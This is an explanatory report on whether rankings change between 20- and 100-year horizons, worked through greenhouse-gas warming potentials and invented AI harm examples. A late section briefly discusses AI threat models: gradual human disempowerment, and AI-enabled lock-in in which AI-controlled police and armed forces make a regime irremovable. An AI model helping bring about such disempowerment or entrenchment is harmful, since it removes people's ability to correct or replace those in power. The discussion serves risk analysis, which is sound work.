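# Time horizons in AI safety indices: whether rankings change between 20 and 100 years, and how far the methane comparison holds

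## Background: safety indices, time horizons and global warming potential

An AI safety index ranks AI models or companies by how much risk they pose or how well they manage it. Climate scientists similarly compare greenhouse gases by adding up the warming each gas causes over a chosen period, usually 20 or 100 years. The choice of period can change which of two fuels ranks as worse for the climate. This report examines whether a ranking of AI models or companies could also reverse if its compilers added up harms over 20 years instead of 100.

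### Composite indices and weights

A ranking of this kind is usually based on a composite index, a single score that combines several others. The compilers first choose the components to score, which for an AI company might include how well it protects its models against theft and how thoroughly it tests them before release. They put every component on the same scale, say 0 to 100, and give each one a weight, which is its share of the total. Then they multiply each score by its weight, add up the results and rank the companies by the sum.

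Suppose an index has only two components, security and testing. Company A scores 80 on security and 40 on testing, while company B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, A gets 60 and B gets 55, so A ranks as the safer company. If the compilers instead put 30% on security and 70% on testing, A gets 52 and B gets 57, so B moves ahead even though neither company did anything different.

Weights also work as exchange rates. Under the 30/70 split, one extra point on testing offsets a loss of about 2.3 points on security. Greenhouse-gas accounting uses the same kind of exchange rate to set how many kilograms of carbon dioxide count as much as one kilogram of methane.

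Unlike the calculation for gases, the arithmetic for companies A and B contains no number of years. A time horizon can enter such an index only if some component or weight is itself a sum of harms over time, as the weights for gases are.

### Three meanings of "time horizon"

In greenhouse-gas accounting, and in this report's comparison of 20 and 100 years, a time horizon is the number of years over which effects are added up. With a 20-year horizon, warming in year 19 counts in full, but warming in year 21 doesn't count.

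Forecasters use "horizon" to mean a cutoff date. They might ask experts how likely an AI-caused catastrophe is before 2050. This forecast horizon limits when the catastrophe may begin, but not how many years of the resulting harm to count. An expert who answers "2%" could have in mind damage that lasts two years or two centuries. Surveys with 20-year and 100-year horizons would therefore cover different sets of events, rather than add up the same harm over two periods.

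In AI research, "time horizon" has another meaning, probably the one most readers of AI news have met. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), proposed a "50%-task-completion time horizon" as a measure of what AI systems can do. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, this was around 50 minutes.

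METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results that is updated over time, put the time horizon of a later model, GPT-5, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Since May 2026 it has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. The page also explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI agent can work on its own, which is a common misreading. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's task-completion horizon may well be relevant to how dangerous the model is, but it gives no information about how long any harm would last.

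### How global warming potential works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, introduced global warming potential (GWP) in 1990. GWP is now the most common way to put different greenhouse gases on one scale. *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions* (Joos, Roth and colleagues, 2013) gives the full definition.

1. Release one kilogram of the gas into the air, all at once. Climate scientists call this a pulse.
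2. Work out how much of that kilogram is still in the air in each later year. Methane has a lifetime of 11.8 years, which means that about 37% of the pulse remains after 11.8 years, about 14% after twice that time, and so on.
3. Convert the amount in the air into its warming effect at that moment, the radiative forcing.
4. Add up the radiative forcing from the day of release to year H, the time horizon.
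5. Do the same for one kilogram of carbon dioxide, and divide the first sum by the second.

Radiative forcing, in step 3, is a change in the Earth's energy budget, measured in watts per square metre. The IPCC defines it as the change in net radiation at the tropopause (the top of the lowest layer of the atmosphere) after the stratosphere above has adjusted, but with temperatures at the surface and in that lowest layer held fixed. The forcing causes warming, which comes later.

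In symbols, the sum in step 4 is the absolute global warming potential, AGWP:

AGWP(x, H) = ∫₀ᴴ A(x) · R(x, t) dt

and the division in step 5 gives the GWP:

GWP(x, H) = AGWP(x, H) ÷ AGWP(CO₂, H)

Here x is the gas, t is the number of years since the release, and H is the time horizon. A(x) is the radiative efficiency, the forcing exerted by one extra kilogram of the gas in the air. R(x, t) is the fraction of that kilogram still in the air after t years. For small releases into air of roughly constant composition, A(x) barely changes, so R(x, t) alone determines the shape of the curve. GWP-20 and GWP-100 are the values for H = 20 and H = 100 years. The units cancel in the division, and carbon dioxide has a GWP of 1 at every horizon because it is the reference gas.

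An AI index that copied this method would need a counterpart for each symbol: a standard event in place of the pulse, a curve showing how the resulting harm fades, a unit for harm per year, and a reference harm to divide by.

### Methane at 20, 100 and 500 years

The supplementary table to the IPCC's 2021 assessment lists both the sums and the ratios, so anyone can redo the division. The sums are in picowatt-years per square metre per kilogram, where a picowatt is a trillionth of a watt.

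| Time horizon | Methane's sum | Carbon dioxide's sum | Methane ÷ carbon dioxide | GWP in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.98 | 0.0243 | 81.5 | 81.2 |
| 100 years | 2.49 | 0.0895 | 27.8 | 27.9 |
| 500 years | 2.50 | 0.314 | 8.0 | 7.95 |

The small gaps between the last two columns come from rounding in the sums. A kilogram of methane counts as much as about 81 kilograms of carbon dioxide over 20 years, 28 over 100 years and 8 over 500 years.

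The ratio of methane's sum to carbon dioxide's at 100 years is roughly a third of its 20-year value because carbon dioxide's sum grows much more, not because methane gets weaker. Between the two horizons, methane's sum rises by about a quarter, from 1.98 to 2.49, while carbon dioxide's grows to 3.7 times its size. Methane delivers about 80% of its 100-year effect in the first 20 years, because most of the gas has left the air by then. Carbon dioxide delivers about 27% of its own in the same period.

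Beyond 100 years, methane's GWP changes almost entirely because its denominator, carbon dioxide's sum, keeps growing. Between year 100 and year 500, methane's sum grows by 0.01, while carbon dioxide's more than triples. Joos and colleagues note that once the horizon is well past methane's lifetime, carbon dioxide alone determines how methane's GWP changes.

In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, the main chapter that the supplementary table belongs to, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues give the forcing from one extra part per billion of each gas. Methane's forcing, including its side effects on ozone and water vapour, is 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ watts per square metre, about 43 times that of carbon dioxide, which is 1.33 × 10⁻⁵. Methane molecules are also lighter, so a kilogram contains 2.75 times as many of them. At the moment of release, the forcing from a kilogram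 of methane is therefore about 118 times (43 × 2.75) that from a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Except in the first few years, when the pattern can differ, this figure falls as the time horizon lengthens.

### Why carbon dioxide has no single lifetime

Methane leaves the air mainly through a chemical reaction, and a single lifetime of 11.8 years describes its decline well enough for this purpose. The IPCC's main table, which gives that figure, lists the lifetime of carbon dioxide as "Multiple".

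Carbon dioxide moves between the atmosphere, the ocean and life on land at many different speeds, and chemical reactions in the air don't destroy it. The surface ocean absorbs some of it within a few years, while the deep ocean takes centuries. Joos and colleagues compared fifteen carbon cycle models to estimate how much added carbon dioxide stays in the air over time. In the models, they added a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon to air with 389 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the 2010 level. After 1,000 years, about 25% was still in the air, give or take 9 percentage points. The ocean had absorbed about 59% and the land the rest.

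A sum of four terms fits the average of the models. *Simple Carbon Cycle Models*, an online textbook chapter, gives it with rounded values:

R(CO₂, t) = 0.22 + 0.22·e^(−t/390) + 0.28·e^(−t/37) + 0.28·e^(−t/4.3)

In the formula, 22% of the pulse stays permanently, another 22% fades with a timescale of 390 years, 28% with one of 37 years, and 28% with one of 4.3 years. About 59% of the pulse therefore remains after 20 years, 41% after 100 years and 28% after 500. For methane, about 18% remains after 20 years and 0.02% after 100.

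The next table shows how much each term contributes to carbon dioxide's sum over the two horizons, in kilogram-years. One kilogram-year is one kilogram in the air for one year.

| Part of a one-kilogram pulse | Total over 20 years | Total over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 kg that stays | 4.4 | 22.0 |
| 0.22 kg, timescale 390 years | 4.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.28 kg, timescale 37 years | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| 0.28 kg, timescale 4.3 years | 1.2 | 1.2 |
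| Whole pulse | 14.2 | 52.3 |

Dividing 14.2 by 52.3 gives 27%, the same share as in the IPCC's table. The match shows that the four terms are enough to explain the result, but it isn't an independent check, because Forster and colleagues had no newer estimate of the response to a pulse than the one from Joos and colleagues. The quickest part of the pulse behaves like methane and adds nothing after 20 years. The part that stays in the atmosphere adds 0.22 kilogram-years every year, so carbon dioxide's sum never levels off.

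Reactions with ocean sediments and the weathering of rock remove the last of the carbon over many thousands to hundreds of thousands of years, although the formula treats it as staying for good. The textbook chapter also links each timescale to a process, such as uptake by land plants or by the deep ocean. These links are best treated as a memory aid, because Joos and colleagues describe the coefficients as fitting parameters that don't directly represent processes.

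The curve also depends on the size of the pulse and how much carbon dioxide is already in the air. A larger pulse leaves a larger fraction in the air, and the same pulse would have left a smaller fraction in pre-industrial times. Joos and colleagues put the 100-year sum for carbon dioxide at 0.0925 in the units of the IPCC's table, with a likely range of 0.068 to 0.117, and any error in that figure carries over into the GWP of every other gas. They still consider the time horizon the most important and most subjective choice in the calculation.

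In *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, Sarofim and Giordano (2018) calculated the forcing from a pulse of each gas under a scenario in which greenhouse gases keep building up. After 100 years, methane's forcing had fallen to 0.04% of its initial level and carbon dioxide's to 22%. The formula gives 41% for the share of carbon dioxide still in the air, but forcing falls further because an extra kilogram traps less heat when the air already holds more of the gas. Standard GWP calculations hold background concentrations constant, so they leave out this effect. With or without it, methane's forcing falls much further than carbon dioxide's over the century.

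### Other values for methane, and what GWP leaves out

The IPCC's main table gives slightly different values: 82.5 and 29.8 for methane from fossil sources at 20 and 100 years, and 79.7 and 27.0 for other methane. The values differ because methane mostly breaks down into carbon dioxide, whose carbon is new to the air if the methane came from a gas well but was in the air recently if it came from a cow. The supplementary table leaves out methane's carbon so that users can count it separately, and its values of 81.2 and 27.9 are the best suited to comparing horizons.

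These differences are small next to the uncertainty, which Forster and colleagues put at about ±26 for the 20-year value for fossil methane and ±11 for the 100-year value. Imprecise measurement does not explain the drop between the two horizons, because even the lowest 20-year figure within those margins, about 57, is above the highest 100-year figure, about 41.

The name "global warming potential" is slightly misleading. Fuglestvedt (2014), a lead author of the IPCC's previous assessment, warned in the talk *Insights from the WGI Perspective* that people often misunderstand GWP because it doesn't include the climate's response. GWP adds up radiative forcing over time, but it doesn't measure the resulting warming or the damage that warming does. Metrics that estimate these effects are closer to what policymakers want to know, but they are also less certain, since each extra step from emissions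 to forcing to temperature to damage needs another model.

One alternative, the global temperature-change potential (GTP), compares how much warmer each gas makes the Earth in a chosen year H, whereas GWP adds up each gas's effect over all the years up to H. The difference is large for a short-lived gas such as methane. In the values that Fuglestvedt presented, methane's GWP falls from 84 at 20 years to 28 at 100 years, a factor of three, while its GTP falls from 67 to 4, a factor of about seventeen. Anyone who wants to build a time horizon into an AI index would likewise have to choose between measuring the total harm up to the horizon year and the harm in that year alone.

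### From GWP values to a single total

Gillenwater and Benchimol (2024), in *Which methane GWP value do I use?*, say the main purpose of GWPs is to allow emissions of different gases to be added together. A company or country multiplies its tonnes of each gas by that gas's GWP and adds up the products to get a total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This total is a composite index, with the gases as components and the GWPs as weights.

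Suppose a plant emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 20 tonnes of methane in a year. With GWP-100, the methane counts as 558 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 36% of a total of 1,558. With GWP-20, it counts as 1,624 tonnes, or 62% of a total of 2,624. Changing the horizon therefore affects the total in the same way as changing the weights did for companies A and B, and it can reverse the ranking of two plants that emit different mixes of gases.

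The 100-year horizon has no special physical significance. The IPCC's first assessment used 20, 100 and 500 years, and Sarofim and Giordano suggest that 100 became the usual choice perhaps partly because it was the middle one. The reporting rules of the UN climate treaties then made it the standard in practice. Gillenwater and Benchimol call the three standard horizons reasonable but arbitrary, and note that the IPCC could just as well have published values for 10, 50 and 300 years.

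## When a change of horizon reverses a ranking

Companies A and B swapped places when the compilers of their index changed its weights. This is a rank reversal, meaning that two options switch order because the method changed rather than the facts.

One option dominates another if it scores at least as well on every component. The ranking of such a pair can't reverse, because no choice of weights can put the dominant option behind. Suppose company C scores 85 on security and 65 on testing, while A scores 80 and 40 and B scores 50 and 60. C dominates both, so it comes first with equal weights, a 30/70 split or any other split.

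In greenhouse-gas accounting, the time horizon determines how much weight each gas gets. A longer horizon can therefore reverse the ranking of two fuels only if each fuel emits more than the other of at least one gas, and even then it may not.

### Methane against other gases, kilogram for kilogram

Methane does not change places with carbon dioxide when the horizon changes from 20 to 100 years. At all three standard horizons, a kilogram of methane counts for more than a kilogram of carbon dioxide and for less than a kilogram of nitrous oxide, a gas that comes mainly from fertilised soils.

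Other gases in the supplementary table of Forster and colleagues do change places.

| Gas | Lifetime in years | GWP-20 | GWP-100 | GWP-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | multiple | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Methane | 11.8 | 81.2 | 27.9 | 7.95 |
| Nitrous oxide | 109 | 273 | 273 | 130 |
| HFC-152a | 1.6 | 591 | 164 | 46.8 |
| CFC-11 | 52 | 8,320 | 6,230 | 2,090 |
| PFC-14 | 50,000 | 5,300 | 7,380 | 10,600 |

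HFC-152a, a refrigerant and aerosol propellant, ranks above nitrous oxide over 20 years, with more than twice the summed forcing per kilogram, but well below it over 100. Almost all of the HFC-152a leaves the air within a decade, so its summed forcing rises only from 14.4 to 14.7 picowatt-years per square metre per kilogram between the two horizons, while nitrous oxide's rises from 6.65 to 24.5. If nitrous oxide decays exponentially with the lifetime in the table, the two sums are equal at a horizon of about 50 years.

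CFC-11, an old refrigerant, and PFC-14, a by-product of aluminium smelting, switch ranks as the time horizon lengthens. Over 20 years, CFC-11's global warming potential is more than 50% higher than PFC-14's. But PFC-14 hardly decays on a human timescale, so it overtakes CFC-11 at a horizon of roughly 75 years, and over 500 years its global warming potential is five times that of CFC-11.

Nitrous oxide has the same GWP at 20 and 100 years even though it decays, because its summed forcing and carbon dioxide's both grow by a factor of about 3.7 between the two horizons. A constant GWP means that a gas fades in step with carbon dioxide over the period, but it doesn't show whether the gas lasts.

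Methane swaps rank with at least one gas, 3,3,4,4-tetrafluorocyclobutene, a fluorinated compound that lasts less than three months in the air. The compound has a GWP of 92.1 at 20 years and 25.6 at 100, which puts it above methane at the shorter horizon and below it at the longer one. The gaps are well inside the margins of error for methane alone, so no conclusion about ranking should rest on this reversal. But the example does show that methane can be the more persistent of two gases.

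### Natural gas and petrol cars

Methane's weight falls as the horizon lengthens, and this reverses rankings of cars, power stations and ship engines, each of which emits a mixture of gases. These are the choices people usually face, since they rarely choose between a kilogram of one gas and a kilogram of another.

*Unmask temporal trade-offs in climate policy debates* (Ocko, Hamburg and colleagues, 2017) compares cars that run on compressed natural gas with petrol cars. Natural gas is mostly methane. Burning it releases less carbon dioxide than burning petrol for the same energy, but some of the gas leaks before it is burnt. The paper gives totals in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per unit of energy.

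| Car | Total with GWP-20 | Total with GWP-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed natural gas | 115 | 80 |
| Petrol | 95 | 89 |

The gas car ranks worse by 20 kilograms with GWP-20 and better by 9 kilograms with GWP-100, although both cars' emissions are the same in each comparison.

When a reversal like this is possible, people can choose the horizon that supports their case. Ocko and colleagues observe that campaigners against shale gas often emphasise GWP-20, while its supporters emphasise GWP-100. Advocates of vegan diets also often prefer GWP-20, because it gives more weight to methane from livestock. But many people use GWP-100 only because it is the usual practice.

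### The condition for a reversal

Take two options that emit carbon dioxide and methane. Option 1 emits c₁ kilograms of carbon dioxide and m₁ of methane, and option 2 emits c₂ and m₂. Let option 1 be the one with more methane and less carbon dioxide, like the gas car. Option 1 ranks worse at horizon H when its total is larger:

c₁ + GWP(H) · m₁ > c₂ + GWP(H) · m₂

Here GWP(H) is methane's global warming potential at that horizon. Collecting the methane on one side and the carbon dioxide on the other gives

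GWP(H) > (c₂ − c₁) ÷ (m₁ − m₂)

The right-hand side is the carbon dioxide that option 1 saves, divided by the extra methane that it emits. This ratio depends on the two cars and not on the horizon, so each pair of options has a fixed threshold. Methane's GWP, on the left-hand side, is the same for all cars but changes with the horizon. The ranking reverses if the GWP is above the threshold at one horizon and below it at the other.

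Ocko and colleagues don't split their totals by gas, but we can work out the split from each car's two totals because only the methane part changes with the horizon. When they wrote, the current values for methane were 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100 years, from the IPCC's *Anthropogenic and Natural Radiative Forcing* (2014), a chapter of its previous assessment. If they used these values, each kilogram of methane adds 56 kilograms more to the 20-year total than to the 100-year total. The gas car's totals differ by 35 kilograms, so it emits 35 ÷ 56, or 0.625 kilograms of methane. That leaves 62.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The petrol car's totals differ by 6 kilograms, which gives 0.107 kilograms of methane and 86 of carbon dioxide.

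The gas car therefore saves 23.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide and emits 0.518 kilograms of extra methane. Dividing the first number by the second gives a threshold of about 45. Methane's weight is far above that at 20 years and far below it at 100. Rounding in the published totals could move the threshold to anywhere between about 43 and 47. Using methane weights of 86 at 20 years and 34 at 100, which account for land and sea taking up less carbon as the climate warms, raises it to 50. The ranking still reverses in both cases.

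Methane's GWP falls to 45 at a horizon of a little over 50 years, going by its 11.8-year lifetime and the four-term formula for carbon dioxide. The petrol car therefore causes less total warming than the gas car over 40 years, but more over 60.

The inequality also shows that a ranking can reverse only if the components differ in persistence, because otherwise their relative weight stays the same. A kilogram of HCFC-22, a refrigerant with a lifetime of 11.9 years, counts as much as about 70 kilograms of methane at 20, 100 and 500 years, because the two gases leave the atmosphere at almost the same rate. Two options that differ only in their emissions of these two gases would keep practically the same order at every horizon.

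Each option must also be better than the other on at least one component. If the gas car emitted less methane as well as less carbon dioxide, it would rank ahead at any positive methane weight. Finally, methane's weight must change enough to cross the threshold. A pair with a threshold of 20 stays in the same order at both standard horizons because methane's weight is above 20 at each, although the option with more methane would move ahead at some longer horizon.

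### Gas against coal

For power stations and heating, the amount of extra methane depends on how much gas leaks from wells, pipelines and other equipment. Gordon, Reuland and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating net life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions intensities from gas and coal*, asked how much gas would have to leak for gas to be as bad as coal. They took median life-cycle emissions from earlier studies, removed the methane to leave only carbon dioxide, and added methane back at different leakage rates. They compared the fuels per unit of energy because most gas goes to heating and industry, not power stations.

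In the baseline case, gas and coal cause equal warming over 20 years if 4.7% of the gas leaks, and over 100 years if 7.6% leaks. A gas system that leaks 6% is therefore worse than coal over 20 years but better over 100. With 4% leakage, gas is better over both periods, and with 9% it is worse over both.

Coal mines leak methane too, so the comparison depends on the difference in methane emissions between the fuels. The two break-even rates are enough to find the leakage rate at which that difference is zero. At break-even, the extra methane multiplied by its GWP equals the carbon dioxide saved, and the saving is the same at both horizons. Solving the two equations with GWPs of 81.2 and 27.9 shows that coal's methane in the baseline matches that of a gas system with about 3% leakage. Below 3%, gas emits less methane and less carbon dioxide than coal, so it dominates. Between 3% and 4.7%, gas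 emits more methane than coal and no longer dominates, but the extra methane is too small to rank it behind coal at either horizon.

Aircraft surveys of US oil and gas fields found leakage from 0.65% to 66.2%. Some gas has leakage below all these limits, and some has leakage far above them. For much of this gas, better measurement of leaks would settle the comparison with coal without agreement on a time horizon.

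The break-even rates also depend heavily on other assumptions. The baseline uses a standard figure of 18 cubic metres of methane per tonne of coal. For mines that contain little methane, the rates fall to about 2% at 20 years and 5% at 100. Burning coal also releases sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that cool the climate for a few days before they settle out. When Gordon and colleagues counted this cooling, in scenarios with different kinds of coal and different exhaust filters, the break-even rates fell from 4.7% to about 1% at 20 years and from 7.6% to 3.3% at 100. At either horizon, including sulphur changes the break-even rate more than switching horizons does, so an apparent dispute about 20 or 100 years may really be about whether to include sulphur.

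Exporting gas by ship makes it compare less favourably with coal. Howarth (2024) estimated the footprint of liquefied natural gas at 160 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule over 20 years, against 120 for coal. Over 100 years the gap closes, but liquefied gas still does no better than coal. Liquefying the gas accounts for 8.8% of its 20-year footprint, and tankers for another 5.5%. Both reduce the saving in carbon dioxide, and the tankers also release some methane in their exhaust. The smaller saving and the extra methane lower the threshold that methane's weight must fall below for gas to beat coal, and by year 100 the weight has at best only just reached it.

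### Four ship engines and one fuel oil

Ships that run on liquefied natural gas (LNG) show nearly every possible outcome of changing the horizon within one set of measurements. In *How can LNG-fuelled ships meet decarbonisation targets?*, Balcombe, Staffell and colleagues (2021) compared four types of gas engine with engines that burn heavy fuel oil, the traditional fuel of large ships. The gas engines differ mainly in their efficiency and in how much methane passes through them unburnt (methane slip).

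The next table applies the condition to emissions from the engine alone, in grams per kilowatt-hour of output. In its totals, one gram of methane is equivalent to 81.2 grams of carbon dioxide over 20 years and 27.9 grams over 100 years. Heavy fuel oil emits 579.4 grams of carbon dioxide and 0.01 grams of methane, so its total is 580 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent at either horizon.

| Gas engine | Carbon dioxide | Methane | Threshold | Total, 20 years | Total, 100 years |
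|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure two-stroke | 430.8 | 0.3 | 512 | 455 | 439 |
| Low-pressure two-stroke | 411.6 | 3.2 | 53 | 671 | 501 |
| Low-pressure four-stroke | 452.1 | 5.3 | 24 | 882 | 600 |
| Spark-ignited | 480.5 | 4.4 | 23 | 838 | 603 |

Only the low-pressure two-stroke engine changes places with fuel oil, because its threshold of 53 lies between methane's weights at 20 and 100 years. The high-pressure engine has so little methane slip that it would rank behind fuel oil only if methane's weight exceeded 512. Methane's weight is at most about 118, at the moment of release, so no horizon can reverse the order. The engine still doesn't quite dominate fuel oil, since it emits slightly more methane. The last two engines rank worse than fuel oil at both horizons.

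Balcombe and colleagues also counted emissions from producing and transporting the fuels, and gave methane a weight of 36 at 100 years. On that basis, emissions are 18% lower than fuel oil's for the high-pressure engine and 8% lower for the low-pressure two-stroke, but higher for the other two engines. The order is the same as in the table. The methane slip figures for the two best engines come from manufacturers, so slip may be higher on real ships.

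They then used the global temperature-change potential (GTP) to track how a ship operating in 2020 affects temperature in each later year. The low-pressure two-stroke engine causes more warming than fuel oil until about 2050 and less after that. The other two low-ranking engines make the same switch around 2070. The 100-year GTP gives methane a weight of only 13, which is below every engine's threshold, so all four gas engines beat fuel oil, by 12% to 26%. For the four-stroke and spark-ignited engines, moving from GWP-20 to GWP-100 does not change the ranking, but moving from GWP-100 to GTP-100 reverses it. The choice between a total over the whole period and a value for a single year can therefore matter more than the number of years.

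Balcombe and colleagues also calculated how much methane could escape, from the well to the ship's exhaust, before gas lost its advantage over fuel oil. Depending on the engine and supply chain, the limit is 0.9% to 2.2% of the gas over a 20-year horizon and 1.5% to 4.9% over 100 years. The ranges overlap, so a good engine judged over 20 years can have a higher limit than a poor one judged over 100.

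### Two invented AI models

The same arithmetic works for any harms that add up over time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI model A initially causes 10 units of harm a year, and that this rate fades with a time constant of 5 years. The time constant works like methane's lifetime, so about 37% of the yearly harm remains after 5 years. Model B causes 1 unit a year forever. For example, A might set off a wave of fraud that declines as banks adapt, while B causes a small but permanent loss. The unit can be any measure of harm, as long as it is the same for both models.

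Over H years the totals are:

A: 50 · (1 − e^(−H/5))

B: H

After 20 years, model A has caused 49 units of harm and model B has caused 20. After 100 years, A has caused 50 and B has caused 100. A therefore ranks as more harmful at 20 years and B at 100 years. Their totals cross near year 50.

A's yearly harm drops below B's much earlier than that, after about 11.5 years. For almost four decades afterwards, B does more harm each year while A still has the larger total. An index that measured only the harm in year 20, as GTP does for temperature, would already rank B as worse.

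The threshold test from the gas car example also works here if short-lived harm and lasting harm are treated as two components of an index. Short-lived harm that starts at one unit a year and fades as A's does adds up to 4.9 units over 20 years, while lasting harm of one unit a year adds up to 20. The relative weight of short-lived harm is therefore 4.9 ÷ 20, or about 0.25. Over 100 years it is 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05. A causes 10 units more of the short-lived harm and B causes 1 unit more of the lasting harm, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1. The weight is above the threshold at 20 years and below it at 100, so A ranks as more harmful over 20 years and B over 100.

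If A also causes 1 unit a year of lasting harm, it matches B on lasting harm and is still worse on short-lived harm. A's totals become 69 over 20 years and 150 over 100 years, against B's 20 and 100, and A ranks as more harmful at every horizon. An index in which the worst models are worst on both short-lived and lasting harms would give the same ranking at any horizon.

The reversal also depends on B's harm lasting a very long time. The next table varies how fast B's harm fades and keeps A's original values, so A's totals are 49 over 20 years and 50 over 100 years in every row.

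| Time constant of B's harm | B over 20 years | B over 100 years | Year in which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fades | 20 | 100 | about 50 |
| 80 years | 18 | 57 | about 78 |
| 55 years | 17 | 46 | about 132 |
| 30 years | 15 | 29 | never |

With a time constant of 30 years, B's harm lasts six times as long as A's, but the ranking never reverses. B's total can't exceed 30, because a harm that starts at 1 unit a year and fades exponentially has an eventual total equal to its time constant in years. A's total levels off at 50. B therefore needs a time constant above 50 years to overtake A at all, and above about 63 years to do so by year 100. With a time constant of 63 years, B's harm would take more than four decades to fall to half its starting rate. To predict a reversal, an analyst therefore needs to know roughly how much longer one harm lasts than the other, and how the two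 compare at the start.

### How large a lead a longer horizon can overturn

If a harm never grows from one year to the next, its 100-year total is at most five times its 20-year total. The harm in each of years 21 to 100 can't exceed the average for the first 20 years, so those 80 years add at most four times the 20-year total. A steady harm, such as B's in its permanent form, reaches this limit. A harm that ends within 20 years has the same total at both horizons.

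So the ratio between two such harms can change by at most a factor of five between 20 and 100 years. If one model's 20-year total is more than five times another's, the longer horizon can't reverse their order. If A had started at 25 units a year instead of 10, its 20-year total would have been about 123 units, six times B's, and even a permanent B would have needed 125 years to catch up.

Kilogram for kilogram, methane's 20-year value is 81 times carbon dioxide's, so we can tell without knowing the details of the carbon cycle that 100 years is too short for carbon dioxide to overtake it. The leads that reversed in the examples were all much smaller. CFC-11's 20-year value is 1.6 times that of PFC-14, HFC-152a's is 2.2 times that of nitrous oxide, the gas car's total is 1.2 times the petrol car's, and A's total is 2.5 times B's.

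Compilers of an AI index could use this limit as a quick first check. They could ignore the horizon for any pair of models whose 20-year harms differ by more than a factor of five, provided they were confident that neither harm grows. That is a fair assumption for gases, since a pulse exerts its strongest forcing soon after release and then fades. But a harm from an AI model could start late, or spread as more people copy a technique, and then the limit would no longer hold. If B's harm starts at 0.1 units a year and grows by 5% annually, it adds up to 3.4 units over 20 years, less than a fourteenth of A's 49. Its total passes A's around year 66 and reaches about 267 units by year 100.

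## Whether AI harms fade at a known rate

The totals for models A and B came from invented time constants. For greenhouse gases, atmospheric scientists can supply real ones. The most serious objection to the comparison is that nobody can do the same for AI:

1. A new horizon changes the relative weight of two effects by a calculable amount only if we know how each effect develops over time.
2. We know this for greenhouse gases.
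3. We don't know it for the harms that AI causes.
4. So a 20-year or 100-year score for an AI model would rest on assumptions about how long its harms last.

All three premises go a little too far, but the conclusion mostly survives.

### How much an analyst needs to know

A harm curve plots over time the harm per year that follows from a cause. An analyst can predict a reversal without knowing the exact curve. Model B overtakes model A by year 100 if B's harm has a time constant above about 63 years. An analyst who was sure that the time constant lay between 100 and 1,000 years could therefore predict the reversal, despite the tenfold uncertainty. A range of 10 to 1,000 years would not be enough, because it includes values below 63 years.

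An analyst comparing two models that cause the same kind of harm may not need to know how fast it fades, because the rate is presumably the same for both.

The duration of some AI harms can be estimated. Suppose a self-driving car kills a 40-year-old who would otherwise have lived to 80. The loss lasts 40 years, so a 20-year horizon counts half of it and a 100-year horizon counts all of it. Life tables provide good data on the average number of years lost at each age. But deaths are an unusually easy case, and most of the harms that worry people about AI have no equivalent of a life table.

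### Five shapes of harm curve

The next table shows how much a harm's total grows between the 20-year and 100-year horizons for five simple curves. The rates are invented, and the permanent and delayed harms add one unit a year once they start.

| Shape | Example | 100-year total ÷ 20-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A cyberattack by an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers for a week | 1 |
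| Fading, time constant 10 years | A chatbot changes people's opinions, and they slowly drift back | 1.2 |
| Permanent | A government uses AI to make its own removal impossible | 5 |
| Growing by 3% a year | People gradually lose influence over the economy and the state | about 23 |
| Delayed until year 30, then permanent | Small failures weaken a financial system until it collapses | no ratio: 0 units, then 70 |

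Misjudging how a harm changes over time can matter more than getting its rate slightly wrong. If two harms have the same 20-year total, but one stays constant and the other grows by 3% a year, the growing harm's 100-year total is about 4.5 times the constant harm's. A 20-year total also leaves out any harm that starts after year 20.

The best-known account of an AI harm that grows over time is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025). Companies and governments currently need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some influence over them. As AI takes over more of these roles, that influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary incentives could drive this process to an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an AI system seizing power.

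*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If a war, an economic crisis or a political backlash stopped that progress, the harm might stop growing or even shrink.

Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right that the harm grows over time, an index would also need to know how fast. At 1% growth a year, the 100-year total is about 8 times the 20-year total, and at 10% it is about 2,400 times. The 2,400 figure can't be realistic, because people can't lose more than all of their influence. Growth must level off at some point, and the compilers would have to guess when.

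Gradual change can also produce delayed harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes disruptions that each do limited damage but together make society less resilient, until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In its main example, AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford basic necessities. The yearly harm might look small until the critical event, so early measurements would be a poor guide to the total.

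Lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of particular values or institutions, would be the clearest permanent harm apart from human extinction. The case for taking it seriously is that AI could prevent the events that have usually ended regimes: rulers die, armies mutiny, and later generations stop believing in the official doctrine. AI systems don't age, exact copies can preserve their goals, and a government with AI-controlled police and armed forces would have no soldiers who could stage a coup.

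Sceptics reply that foreign rivals, natural disasters or faults in the AI systems themselves could still bring down a regime that looks permanent. The argument from exact copying addresses only some of these threats. In an online discussion of Christian Tarsney's work on longtermism, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, one commenter concluded that reducing existential risks other than extinction should have slightly lower priority than they had thought, since later events can undo a bad regime but not an extinction.

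### How long persuasion by chatbots lasts

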